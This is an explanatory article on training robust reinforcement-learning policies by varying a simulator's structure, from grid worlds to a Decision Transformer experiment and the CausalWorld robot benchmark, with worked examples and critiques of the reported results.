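# Changing a simulator's structure to train robust policies

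## What it means to change a simulator's structure

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Much of this learning happens in simulators, where a robot can fall over a million times without needing repair. A policy, the rule by which the agent picks its actions, often does well in the simulator where the agent learned it and badly elsewhere, even when the difference looks trivial to a person. One remedy is to train the agent on many versions of the simulator. Designers add walls, alter friction or rename an agent's tools, gather experience from each version, and hope that the resulting policy will cope with conditions that nobody simulated.

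Researchers have tried this with grid worlds, robot arms and hands, and agents built on language models. Their results are hard to compare partly because they use terms differently. "A new version of the simulator" can mean several different operations, and "counterfactual" is now used for more than one of them. Distinguishing these operations requires ideas from reinforcement learning and from causal inference, the study of what happens when someone changes one part of a system and leaves the rest alone.

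### A small grid with a goal

The standard description of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a transition function p(s'|s,a). The transition function gives the probability of landing in state s' after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

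An agent moves on a grid with three rows and five columns. It starts at the left end of the middle row, and the goal is at the right end of the same row. At each step the agent tries to move up, down, left or right. The floor is slippery, so a move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise the agent stays where it is. It also stays in place if it tries to move off the edge. The agent loses 1 point at every step and gains 10 for reaching the goal. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 20 steps, whichever comes first.

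The state is just the agent's cell. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each cell, and the return is the sum of rewards over an episode. Many formulations also multiply later rewards by a discount factor below 1, which this grid doesn't need. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The best policy in this grid is to press "right" until the agent arrives. Because of the slips, this takes about 4.4 steps on average, for an expected return of about 5.6.

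An agent can learn this by acting in the grid and seeing what happens. It can also learn offline, from a fixed log of earlier transitions, without acting itself. A log from an agent that always pressed "right" contains nothing about the top and bottom rows.

### Adding one wall

Adding a wall to the centre cell changes the environment's structure, meaning the features that stay fixed during an episode and shape what actions do. Φ stands for these features. In *Transfer learning with causal counterfactual reasoning in Decision Transformers*, Boustati, Chockler and McNamee (2021) write the family of possible environments as p(s'|s,a,Φ) and use it for a grid-world experiment with random walls. They also give a new physics engine in a robot simulator as an example of a structural change. The notation do(Φ = φ) denotes an intervention, which sets Φ to the value φ from outside and so picks out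 one member of the family, called a variant.

A fixed environment can still contain moving objects. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of obstacles that move one cell per step. The environment is fixed because the rule for moving them stays constant. Replacing that rule with random or two-cell moves changes the environment.

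The wall affects only 8 of the open grid's 56 cell-action pairs (4 actions in each of 14 cells, excluding the goal, where the episode ends). Four of these pairs belong to the centre cell, where the agent can no longer stand. The other four are the moves into the centre from its neighbours. For example, pressing "right" in the cell just west of centre used to move the agent with probability 0.9, but after do(Φ = centre wall) the agent always stays put. The remaining 48 pairs keep the same transition probabilities.

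The policy fails even though most of what the agent learned about the grid is still true. It moves one cell to the right, reaches the wall, and keeps choosing "right" until the episode ends, for a return of −20. The task is still easy because a detour through the top row takes six successful moves and returns about 3.3. But training never taught the agent to prefer one action over another when "right" stops working.

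Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, ran nearly this experiment. They trained an agent in a small grid with a clear path through the middle, then placed obstacles across that path. The agent followed its old route and collided. A simple safety device that replaced each dangerous move with "stop" prevented the collision but left the agent stuck in front of the obstacle. Retraining in the changed grid recovered the shortest path, so the algorithm could learn the new layout. The lava world in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) is an older test of the same form, in which a bridge over lava moves up or down by one cell between training and testing.

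The notation do(Φ = φ) means that Φ is set by intervention, which differs from conditioning on an observed value of Φ. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) illustrates the difference with a clinic where physicians give one treatment only to the oldest patients, who would not recover on either treatment. In the clinic's records, that treatment has a recovery rate of zero and looks like the worse choice. If it were assigned regardless of age, 40% of patients would recover, more than with the alternative. The records mix the treatment's effect with the reasons for choosing it. An intervention separates them because it replaces the mechanism that assigns treatment and leaves every other mechanism as it was. A designer who edits a simulator's wall map intervenes in the same way. Logs from many buildings would not isolate the effect of the walls like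 this, since buildings with more walls probably differ in other ways too.

### Three meanings of "counterfactual"

Boustati and colleagues call their altered grids "counterfactual environments", but in the stricter vocabulary of causal inference they are interventions. A counterfactual asks how a run that already happened would have gone after a change, with that run's random events held fixed, whereas an intervention makes the change and draws the random events anew.

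We can write the grid as a deterministic rule plus noise. The next state is s' = f(s, a, Φ, u), where u is a random number that determines whether the agent slips on this step. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) note in *Look Back* that any MDP can be written this way.

**Drawing a new variant** means changing Φ, drawing fresh values of u, and running the policy. The result shows what would happen in a grid like this. Most work on structural variation does this. For example, Boustati and colleagues collect new runs of an already trained policy on freshly sampled wall layouts.

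**Replaying an episode.** Suppose the agent slipped once in the open grid, on its second step, and so reached the goal in five steps with a return of 5. What would have happened in that same episode with a wall in the top left corner? *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) sets out the usual recipe, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

1. Abduction: work out which noise values fit the observed episode. Here that means a slip on step two and no others.
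2. Action: make the intervention, do(Φ = corner wall).
3. Prediction: run the changed model with the recovered noise in place of a new random seed.

The replay reaches the goal in five steps again, so the corner wall made no difference to this episode. A fresh run in the same variant might return 6 or 4 by chance. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) points out that the recipe reduces to an ordinary intervention if the abduction step is empty.

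**Changing only the agent's action** leaves Φ and the noise as they were and tests whether another move would have done better. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) uses the example of a car that takes a different action while the other road users move exactly as they did. Predicting from the history and the new action alone is a different task, because the other cars may then do something else. Holding the noise fixed makes the comparison cleaner because, as Kim and colleagues note, the two runs then differ only in the action, whereas independent runs also differ by luck. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) quantifies this benefit for robot manipulation. Pairing the runs multiplies the variance of the estimated advantage by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes, so a correlation of 0.9 leaves a tenth of the variance.

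Replays need more than an MDP, however. The transition probabilities specify how often the agent slips, but not whether "up" would also have failed on a step where "right" slipped. The floor may have been wet at that moment, so that every move would have failed. Or each action may slip independently, in which case "up" would have worked nine times in ten. Both accounts fit the same transition probabilities but lead to different replays. This is why *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) states that MDP counterfactuals have no unique answer. To get one, researchers either add an assumption about the noise or use a simulator whose code and random seed determine the outcome.

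The difference matters less when training a policy to do well on average. *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes* (2022) reports a grid-world check in which the distribution of paths sampled directly after an intervention was indistinguishable from that of replays pooled over many observed paths. Fresh variants are simpler to produce, and they are enough unless someone needs to know about a particular episode.

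### Structure and appearance

Repainting the grid's floor is a different kind of change to the simulator. Wibowo and colleagues split one step of interaction into five parts that can each change: the starting state, how states produce observations, how the policy's choices become executed actions, the transitions, and the rewards. New textures or lighting change how states produce observations, p(o|s), but not the transitions, p(s'|s,a). The old route is still the best one after a repaint, so the policy only has to ignore the paint, whereas a new wall requires it to do something different.

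Structural changes fall into roughly three types. Changes to geometry affect walls, object shapes and layouts. Changes to dynamics affect friction, mass, gravity and anything else that determines how things move. Changes to the interface affect how the agent acts, such as through the buttons of a controller or the tools of a language-model agent. Swapping the grid's "left" and "right" buttons alters the transitions in almost every cell without moving any walls.

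The boundaries between these kinds of change are not always clear. A new wall usually shows up in the camera image, so it also changes appearance. It counts as a change of transitions if the state is only the agent's position, and as a change of starting state if the state includes the map. Interface changes are harder to fit into the formalism, because Kirk and colleagues assume that all variants share one set of actions, and adding or removing a tool changes that set.

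A good test can still separate these kinds of change. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) describes one for world models, which are learned models that predict how an environment responds to actions. One test environment mirrors the training layout left to right and keeps the dynamics, so a model that had only memorised the training room should fail there. Another keeps the layout but inverts the relation between a visible cue and what happens next, which should cause a model that relied on the cue to fail.

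Success on one kind of change is weak evidence of success on others. In grid-world experiments with three standard learning algorithms, Wibowo and colleagues found that the ranking of the algorithms depended on which part of the environment had changed. Benchmarks also test some kinds of change more than others. Of the 55 environments Kirk and colleagues listed, 42 varied the state (mostly layouts), 29 the observations and only 19 the dynamics. Their explanation is that rearranging or recolouring objects takes less work than building a physics engine with adjustable settings.

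### Averaging over variants

Once there is a family of environments, training needs a goal that covers all of it. The basic one is the average return over sampled variants:

J(π) = Σ p(φ) · R(π, φ), summed over all φ

Here p(φ) is the probability of drawing variant φ, and R(π, φ) is the expected return of policy π in that variant. Kirk and colleagues define the same quantity for a contextual MDP, in which a "context" determines the variant at the start of each episode and stays fixed until the episode ends. Domain randomization means drawing the settings at random from fixed ranges.

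The choice of p(φ) matters a great deal, even in the small grid. The table gives the expected returns of three policies in each grid and averaged over two mixtures of the grids.

| Policy | Open grid | Centre wall | Wall in half of variants | Wall in 5% of variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always straight | 5.6 | −20 | −7.2 | 4.3 |
| Always detour | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Looks at the map, then chooses | 5.6 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 5.4 |

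Suppose the agent sees only its own position and must commit to one action per cell. If half the variants have the wall, the policy with the highest average return always takes the detour, which lowers its return in the open grid. If only 5% have the wall, the best policy goes straight and fails completely in those grids. A policy can therefore have a high average return and still fail completely in some variants, which is one reason some researchers prefer other objectives, such as minimax regret (minimizing the largest shortfall from the best achievable return).

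The last row shows what the policy gains by observing the variant. A policy with memory could get part of that benefit by trying "right" a few times and then going around. However, *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites earlier findings that direct access to the variant's settings does not always help in practice.

Random sampling also wastes effort, because the agent learns little from mazes that are impossible or trivial to solve. Kirk and colleagues point out that many random arrangements of blocks produce mazes of each kind.

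### Inside and outside the training ranges

Testing a policy trained on many variants is called interpolation when the test settings are within the limits of the training settings, and extrapolation when they are beyond them. Suppose each training grid has one wall, in some cell of the middle row. Testing on a grid with one wall in a middle-row cell not used in training is roughly interpolation, while testing on a grid with three walls is extrapolation.

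When a simulator has more than one setting, there is a case between interpolation and extrapolation. Kirk and colleagues imagine training a policy with friction anywhere from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity anywhere from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. Testing the policy with friction at 0.5 and gravity at 1 is plain interpolation. Setting both to 0.5 combines values the policy has trained on separately but never together. They call this combinatorial interpolation. Setting friction to 0.2 is extrapolation, whatever the gravity.

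They expect standard reinforcement learning to handle the easier end of this scale, but see no reason for it to work on entirely unseen values unless the designer adds prior knowledge or lets the policy adapt during the test. Extrapolating along an ordered quantity, such as the number of walls, should be easier than extrapolating to a new category, such as a tile type absent from training.

A common measure is the generalisation gap, the average return on the training variants minus the average return on the test variants. The gap is informative only alongside the raw test score, because a policy that acts at random does equally badly on both sets and has a gap of about zero. Distinguishing interpolation from extrapolation also requires knowing each variant's settings, but many benchmarks generate each level from a single random seed. In Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games, the usual protocol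 trains on 200 seeds and tests on the full range. The seeds alone don't show whether a test level has more obstacles than any training level or just a new arrangement of them.

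## Added walls in a grid world, used to train a Decision Transformer

Boustati and colleagues started with a policy for one maze and a simulator that could generate thousands of others. They ran the policy on altered mazes, recorded what happened, and trained a new policy on the recordings instead of retraining by trial and error on all the mazes. The new policy reached the goal more often than the old one in mazes that were new to both.

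The mazes come from MiniGrid, a collection of small simulated rooms for testing learning algorithms. Each room has a fixed number of obstacles in random positions. The experiment had five steps:

1. Train a policy on one layout with six obstacles (the source environment).
2. Run that policy on the source layout and record its trajectories, meaning the states, actions and rewards of each run.
3. Generate 2,000 other layouts with six obstacles and record the same policy's trajectories there.
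4. Train a new policy, a Decision Transformer, on the recordings.
5. Test the old and new policies on 1,000 unseen layouts, with six obstacles in an easy setting and seven in a hard one.

### The old policy

The source policy was trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO alternates between collecting a batch of experience with the current policy and making several passes over that batch to adjust the neural network. For each action, it estimates an advantage Â, which is how much better the outcome was than usual from that state. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

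Several passes over one batch can push the policy too far, to a point where the batch no longer describes its behaviour. PPO guards against this with the ratio r between an action's probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one. It maximizes the average of

min(r · Â, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â)

where "clip" holds r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is typically 0.2. Take an action with probability 0.5 and an advantage of 2. Raising its probability to 0.6 gives r = 1.2 and an objective of 2.4. Raising it to 0.9 gives r = 1.8, but the objective stays at 2.4, so there is no reason to go that far on this batch. If the advantage is −2 instead, raising the probability to 0.9 costs the full −3.6, because the minimum ignores the clip when a change makes things worse. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman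 and colleagues measured 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no limit at all.

The objective depends only on the layouts that the agent visits. A PPO agent trained on one layout can therefore score well by learning one route, much like the policy that always presses "right" in the open grid.

### Recording it on new layouts

A policy that keeps pushing against a wall produces a useless recording, so Boustati and colleagues added a fail-safe. Whenever the PPO agent got stuck against a wall, it explored for ten steps before returning to the old policy.

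In the small grid with a centre wall, the always-right agent would bump into the wall and then move at random. Some of those moves might take it into the top row. The old policy would then take it to the top right corner, where it would get stuck again, and more random moves might bring it down to the goal. The recorded route is inefficient, but it includes a way around the wall that the old policy never learned.

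Other evidence suggests that this kind of coverage helps. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, 2024) traces many failures of offline learning to test states that the training data does not cover, and reports that data from a mediocre policy can help if it covers many states.

The fail-safe also complicates the comparison with the old policy. The recordings come from PPO combined with exploration, which probably solves more layouts than PPO alone. Boustati and colleagues do not say whether the PPO agent kept the fail-safe in the final tests. If it did not, part of the new policy's advantage may come from the exploratory moves, which a designer could have added to the old policy without retraining it.

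### Learning from the recordings

The Decision Transformer treats control as a problem of predicting the next item in a sequence. It uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models. Each time step contributes three items: the return-to-go, the state and the action. The return-to-go is the sum of rewards from that step to the end of the episode:

R_t = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T

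In the open grid, a run that reaches the goal in four steps without slipping has a return of 6. Each step subtracts 1 point, so the returns-to-go are 6, 7, 8 and 9. A run that spends all 20 steps against the centre wall has returns-to-go of −20, −19 and so on up to −1. During training, the network receives a stretch of the recording up to the current state and learns to predict the action that came next.

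To use the trained network, the user chooses a target return, such as 6. The network predicts an action that fits this target, the agent takes it, and the program subtracts the reward from the target before the next step. Failed runs can stay in the training data because they are labeled with their low returns, and a high target should keep the agent from imitating them.

Setting a high target return doesn't always work. In the bachelor's thesis *Performance of Decision Transformer in multi-task offline reinforcement learning*, Bieszczad (2024) trained Decision Transformers in a four-room MiniGrid world where reaching the goal earned 1 and failing earned 0. They performed best with a target return of 0, the value for failure. Bieszczad attributes this to how rarely rewards occur in that environment, but the result suggests that the target did little to pick out good behaviour.

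The Decision Transformer also has trouble combining recordings that are each only partly useful. Suppose one run gets past the wall and then wanders until time runs out, while another starts beyond the wall and goes straight to the goal. Algorithms that estimate the value of each state can join the good halves, because a state's value depends on the best outcome that can follow it. The Decision Transformer doesn't estimate these values, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes difficulty with this joining, called "trajectory stitching", as its central limitation. This matters here because the old policy often got stuck, so the recordings probably contained few complete detours.

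### Weighting by treatment effect

To favour the better recordings, Boustati and colleagues borrowed the average treatment effect from causal inference. The treatment here is the change of layout, and the effect is the resulting change in the old policy's return:

ATE(φ) = Σ_t ( E_φ[r_t] − E_source[r_t] )

The sum runs over the time steps of an episode. E_φ[r_t] is the old policy's expected reward at step t in variant φ, and E_source[r_t] is the same quantity in the source layout.

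Suppose the old policy averages 0.9 in the source layout. In one variant, it reaches the goal a quarter of the time, for a return of 0.8, and gets −1 otherwise. Its average there is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−1) = −0.55, so the effect of the new layout is −0.55 − 0.9 = −1.45. In another variant, the obstacles are not on the old route, so the policy still averages 0.9 and the effect is 0.

Boustati and colleagues rank the variants by this effect and draw training trajectories more often from the successful end of the ranking. They give no formula for turning an effect into a sampling probability. For example, if a quarter of the recordings are successes and the sampler draws each success five times as often as each failure, successes make up 62.5% of the training data.

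### Results

The table gives the average results for all six agents. "Source" means recordings from the original layout, and "variants" means recordings from the 2,000 altered ones.

| Agent | Reward, six obstacles | Episode length, six obstacles | Episode length, seven obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old PPO policy | −0.55 | 211.56 | 169.84 |
| Decision Transformer, source | −0.60 | 206.60 | 151.56 |
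| Decision Transformer, variants | −0.29 | 185.88 | 156.02 |
| Decision Transformer, source and variants | −0.34 | 180.14 | 143.04 |
| Decision Transformer, variants, weighted | about 0 | 142.34 | 136.87 |
| Decision Transformer, source and variants, weighted | about 0 | 134.60 | 124.24 |

With seven obstacles, the average rewards were mostly between −0.64 and −0.26, and the weighted agent with both kinds of recording again did best.

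The agent trained only on source recordings did no better than the old policy, and both reached the goal in fewer than 30% of the six-obstacle layouts, so the switch to a Decision Transformer can't explain the later gains. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning (2020)* explains why such a policy should struggle. Once an offline policy enters states unlike those in its data, it can keep making mistakes until the end of the episode. In the worst case, its total error grows with the square of the episode's length, whereas the error of a policy that practises in the environment grows only in proportion to the length. In a new layout, the agent trained on source recordings could be in unfamiliar states from the first step.

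Copying a policy can improve generalization without new kinds of data. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that larger ensembles of copied policies did better in new conditions on a simulated arm. But a single copy didn't help in the grid world.

Adding the variants raised the average reward by about 0.3, and weighting added roughly another 0.3. Without weighting, adding the source recordings to the variants lowered the reward slightly, from −0.29 to −0.34, and shortened episodes by about six steps. The drop in reward could easily be chance, since each average over 1,000 layouts has a standard error of about 0.03 if a success is worth about 0.8 and a failure −1. The gains from variants and from weighting are much larger than that, but Boustati and colleagues report no repeated training runs, and Bieszczad found, on a much smaller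 dataset, that the random seed mattered at least as much as the training settings.

We have to guess how rewards convert into success rates, because Boustati and colleagues do not state their reward function. The Farama Foundation's *Dynamic Obstacles* page describes a related MiniGrid task, which gives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit) for reaching the goal and subtracts 1 for a collision. Under that formula, a success that uses 22% of the allowed steps would receive 0.8. If failures receive −1, an average reward of 0 means a success rate of about 56%, so even the best agent would fail in more than four layouts out of ten.

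Episode lengths are comparable only within a column. Every agent had shorter episodes with seven obstacles than with six, although the task was harder. A different step limit or grid size would produce this pattern, but the authors don't explain it.

### How new the test layouts were

In the easy setting, the same generator produced the training variants and the test layouts from different random seeds. If each obstacle fills one of 34 available cells, six obstacles allow about 1.3 million layouts, so probably only one or two of the 1,000 test layouts matched any of the 2,000 training variants. The new policy therefore had to do more than recall whole layouts. But this was still a test of interpolation, because the test layouts came from the distribution the new policy had trained on. The old policy had not trained on layouts of this kind.

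The hard setting adds one obstacle to every test layout, which makes it a slight extrapolation from training. Removing any obstacle from a seven-obstacle layout leaves a six-obstacle layout that the generator could have produced for training, and most of the agent's path will pass through familiar surroundings. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the agent would handle long corridors, doors, rooms with twenty obstacles, or changes to how it moves.

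Some of the random layouts may also have been impossible to solve, and the authors do not say whether their generator excludes these. If it doesn't, no policy could succeed on every layout, and the highest possible success rate would be lower with seven obstacles than with six.

### Is the weighting more than a filter for success?

The formula for the treatment effect subtracts the old policy's return in the source layout. That return is the same for every variant, so ranking variants by treatment effect gives the same order as ranking them by the old policy's average return.

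Boustati and colleagues changed the layout with every episode, which implies one run per layout. With only one run, the estimated effect of a layout is that run's return minus a constant, so the weighting favours runs with high returns. It is correct to call this a treatment effect, since the layouts are interventions, but a designer could have computed the same ranking without using causal inference.

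With many runs per layout, weighting by treatment effect would differ from keeping every successful run, and might be worse. In the variant with an effect of −1.45, one run in four succeeds. That run contains a detour, which the new policy needs to learn. A filter that keeps every successful run would keep it, but a sampler that ranks whole variants would rarely draw it because the other three runs failed. The sampler would more often draw runs from layouts with an effect near 0, where the obstacles happened to miss the old route and the recordings mostly repeat what the old policy already did.

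The missing control is therefore a Decision Transformer trained only on successful runs, with no reference to the source layout. If it matched the weighted agents, the gain would come from data selection in general. I expect it would come close, because the procedures are so similar. Either way, a Decision Transformer should already be able to separate good runs from bad ones by their returns-to-go, so the large gain from changing the mixture suggests that the target return did not separate them well.

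### The comparison with direct training

The simulator that produced the 2,000 variants could also have been used to train a PPO agent directly, with a new layout for each episode, which is ordinary domain randomization. The experiment does not include such an agent. All its comparisons are with a policy trained on a single layout.

A PPO agent trained directly in the simulator would have shown how much of the achievable return the Decision Transformer recovered. If PPO had averaged 0.7 on the test layouts, learning from the old policy's recordings would look like a poor substitute. If PPO had also ended near 0, either the layouts were very hard or the recordings were about as useful as direct practice. A fair comparison would give both methods the same simulator time. One run on each of 2,000 layouts, at about 210 steps per episode, comes to roughly 420,000 steps, less than half of the million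 that Schulman and colleagues allowed for each of their robot tasks. The offline method may use simulator steps efficiently at that scale, but only an experiment could show it.

The comparison matters because the method needs the same kind of simulator as direct training. Boustati and colleagues say that the simulator must be faithful and that the designer must be able to change its structure. They say this is unrealistic for most problems and describe their work as a proof of concept for the case of full knowledge. Later Decision Transformer methods, including those in *Beyond the Known* and *Reward-Preserving Counterfactual State Editing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, generate altered experience from logged data instead. A designer with a good simulator might also let an algorithm choose the layouts rather than draw them at random.

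### Later tests on unseen levels

In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) make part of the missing comparison on a larger scale. They recorded fully trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games, trained six offline methods on a million recorded transitions, and tested them on 100 unseen levels per game. Every offline method did worse than PPO on both the training levels and the new ones. PPO with random layouts would therefore probably have done better in the grid world too.

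The best offline method was behavioural cloning, which learns to copy the recorded action in each state. The Decision Transformer came close to it on the training levels but fell well behind on new ones. The ranking of the methods stayed the same when half the data came from an earlier PPO agent with half the expert's score. When the researchers trained and tested on a single level, offline methods matched PPO on most games. They struggled to learn from many levels at once and generalise to new ones.

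Behavioural cloning may be a worse choice for recordings as poor as those in the wall experiment, because it can't distinguish a detour from a collision. In Bieszczad's small experiment, the Decision Transformer solved more cases on unseen four-room layouts than cloning did, and cloning got worse when half the recorded actions were random. But the Decision Transformer didn't consistently solve more than 60% of the unseen cases, and the set of optimal recordings contained only 324 steps.

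In these experiments, varying the training environments mattered more than adding data. Mediratta and colleagues increased the number of training levels from 200 to as many as 100,000, and separately increased the amount of data. More levels clearly improved the results on new levels for all the offline methods, while more data did not. Bieszczad's results with random actions are consistent with this. The random actions gave the Decision Transformer a wider view of the same rooms, which helped with new starting points and goals that the agent could have reached during training, but not when the doors had moved. This evidence suggests that running each of 2,000 layouts once was a sensible use of simulator time, although Boustati and colleagues did not test other numbers.

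Weighting by treatment effect skews the data towards layouts where the old policy's route still works, because the policy succeeds most often there. This may be a drawback. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) examined recordings as a supplement to online training in Procgen. Recordings from a random policy were nearly as useful as those from a trained one, provided they covered the levels evenly. In two of the games, data skewed towards easier levels left the agent without strategies for the hard ones. In the wall experiment, the benefit of seeing more successes evidently outweighed this drawback, at least on average. Breaking down the results by difficulty, for example by whether an obstacle blocked the old route, would show whether performance also improved in the harder layouts.

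Varied training data can also do harm. *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combined recordings of simulated bodies performing tasks with different objectives and found that the extra data lowered the performance of all three offline methods it tested, by more than half for a humanoid. The variety in the wall experiment is more favourable because every run had the same goal and only the route changed.

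How the variants are used in training may matter as much as how many there are. Boustati and colleagues put everything into one dataset. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, compared that approach with a consistency loss, which penalizes the policy for responding differently to a state and an altered copy of it. Their agent controlled a simulated arm whose shoulder sat at one of four positions around a circle during training and anywhere on the circle in testing. Policies trained with the consistency loss generalized best for both offline algorithms they tried.

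The penalty works only if the designer knows in advance that the agent should take the same action in the altered state, or one that follows from the original action by a known rule. The designer knows this when rotating an arm's surroundings, mirroring a grid or repainting a floor. But when an added wall blocks the agent's path, the agent needs a different action that no known rule gives, so the designer still needs recordings of an agent finding its way around.

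## CausalWorld: changing each physical property of a block-building robot

Weight and friction are harder for an agent to deal with than an added wall, which is usually visible and either blocks a route or doesn't. They vary continuously, and the agent often can't detect them until it touches something. *CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) introduced a simulator for studying changes in such properties one at a time. A robot with three fingers moves blocks around a small arena, and the designer can set the weight of the blocks, the friction of the floor, the strength of gravity and dozens of other variables.

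The robot is a simulated TriFinger, an open-source machine that a laboratory can build for about $5,000. Each of its three fingers has three joints, so an action is nine numbers, such as a target angle for each joint. The task is always to fill a goal shape with blocks, and it ranges in difficulty from pushing one block across the floor to building whole structures. The score, fractional success, is the share of the goal's volume that the blocks fill. If a 6.5 cm cube ends up 1.3 cm off target along one edge, the score is 0.8.

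### Two ranges for each property

For each variable, Ahmed and colleagues define two ranges, space A and space B, that meet only at their boundary. Designers train agents in space A and can test them in unfamiliar conditions using space B.

| Property | Space A | Space B |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity (m/s²) | 7 to 10 | 4 to 7 |
| Floor friction | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Block mass | 15 to 45 g | 45 to 100 g |
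| Block edge | 5.5 to 7.5 cm | 7.5 to 9.5 cm |
| Block's distance from the centre | 0 to 11 cm | 11 to 15 cm |

Testing in space B therefore requires the agent to extrapolate. A designer can also take just one property from space B and keep the rest in space A. If an agent succeeds when every property comes from space A but fails when only the mass comes from space B, the change in mass caused the failure.

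Small programs called intervention actors make the changes. At each time step, an actor reads the variables and may overwrite some of them. Its schedule sets its first and last episodes, the time step at which it acts, and how often it repeats. An actor that redraws the mass and friction at the start of every episode does ordinary domain randomization. Another could make a block heavier halfway through a push. Designers can combine actors into a curriculum, which sets the order in which the agent meets the variants. They can also write their own actors, for example to widen the ranges as the agent succeeds.

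For testing, Ahmed and colleagues define 12 protocols. Each one redraws certain properties at the start of every episode and leaves the rest at their default values. ("Pose" means position and orientation.)

| Protocol | Properties that vary | Space |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | None | A |
| P1, P2 | Block mass | A, B |
| P3 | Block size | A |
| P4 | Block's starting pose | A |
| P5 | Goal pose | A |
| P6 | Both poses | B |
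| P7, P8 | Both poses and block mass | A, B |
| P9 | Both poses, block mass and floor friction | B |
| P10, P11 | Everything | A, B |

P1 to P5 each isolate one property, and comparing protocols can isolate others. For example, P8 and P9 differ only in floor friction, so an agent that does well on P8 and badly on P9 probably has trouble with friction. But mass is the only property that the protocols test alone in both spaces, and large blocks appear only in P11, along with every other change.

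### Training 180 agents

Ahmed and colleagues compared three curricula. The first changed nothing between episodes, the second changed the goal's pose every episode, and the third changed all the task variables at once, within space A. They trained 180 agents, applying each curriculum to four tasks (pushing a block, picking it up, moving it over a barrier, and stacking two blocks) with three learning algorithms and five random seeds.

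The agents learned with PPO, which the wall experiment also used, or with SAC or TD3, which learn from a store of past experience. PPO ran for up to 100 million steps and the others for 10 million. Besides the reward for filling the goal, every agent received a hand-designed reward for moving its fingers towards the block and the block towards the goal, because no agent succeeded with the first reward alone.

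With enough practice, the agents learned the tasks with one block, but none learned to stack. Their stacking scores stayed below 0.5, the score an agent gets for putting the lower block in place and ignoring the upper one.

The researchers then ran 200 episodes of each protocol. On the pushing task, agents trained without any changes did well in the default setting and when the block started somewhere new. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that these agents had knocked the block around the arena while exploring, so they had practised from many positions. But these agents did badly when the goal moved. Agents trained with varied goals handled new goal poses well and otherwise had much the same strengths and weaknesses.

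When everything varied at once, the agents learned almost nothing, even after 100 million steps. They scored badly on the same variants they trained on, so the problem was a failure to learn rather than a failure to generalize.

### Too little training, or no strategy that fits?

Ahmed and colleagues offer two explanations. The agents may have needed more data and updates because the problem was much harder. Or there may be no single strategy that works for all the settings, since the agents had to act without knowing them.

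The second explanation has some physical basis. An agent can see the block's size and position, but not its mass, the friction or the gravity. The force needed to slide a block is proportional to the product of mass, friction and gravity. Across space A, mass varies by a factor of 3, friction by 2 and gravity by about 1.4. The hardest block to move therefore needs about 8.6 times as much force as the easiest, so a push that barely moves the first would send the second across the arena.

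However, the agent observes the block at every step, so it can keep pushing until the block arrives. The second explanation also applies mainly to policies without memory, like the small networks in this experiment. A policy with memory could nudge the block, see how far it slides and adjust. *Model-based controller assisted domain randomization for transient vibration suppression* (2025) therefore looks for a policy that depends on the history.

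The flat learning curves also fit the second explanation poorly. Even if no strategy suits every setting, training should still find a compromise. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), randomizing too widely usually produces a conservative policy, which chooses actions that are safe across the whole range but loses speed or precision. Such a policy would push slowly and get a mediocre score. An agent with almost no success seems more likely to have never started learning.

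Results from the same robot also favour the first explanation. In *Transferring Dexterous Manipulation from GPU Simulation to a Remote Real-World TriFinger* (2021), Allshire, Mittal and colleagues trained a single policy to pick up a cube and hold it in any requested pose, which is harder than pushing. They varied the cube's mass and friction by up to 30% either way and the table's friction by up to 50%, and trained for billions of steps. The policy had no memory and no access to these settings, but it succeeded 83% of the time on a real robot. The range of table friction was proportionally wider than the range of floor friction in space A. However, the cube's size varied by only 3%, and the mass range was narrower than in space A. The researchers also used a different simulator and reward, and during training they gave the value network (the part that estimates future reward) information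 that the policy lacked. Their success therefore doesn't prove that more steps alone would have been enough for the agents in CausalWorld.

If scores rise when the same networks are trained on the same variants for much longer, the original agents were undertrained. Long training runs are now fast. Allshire and colleagues report more than 50,000 simulated steps per second on one graphics card, so 100 million steps take about half an hour.

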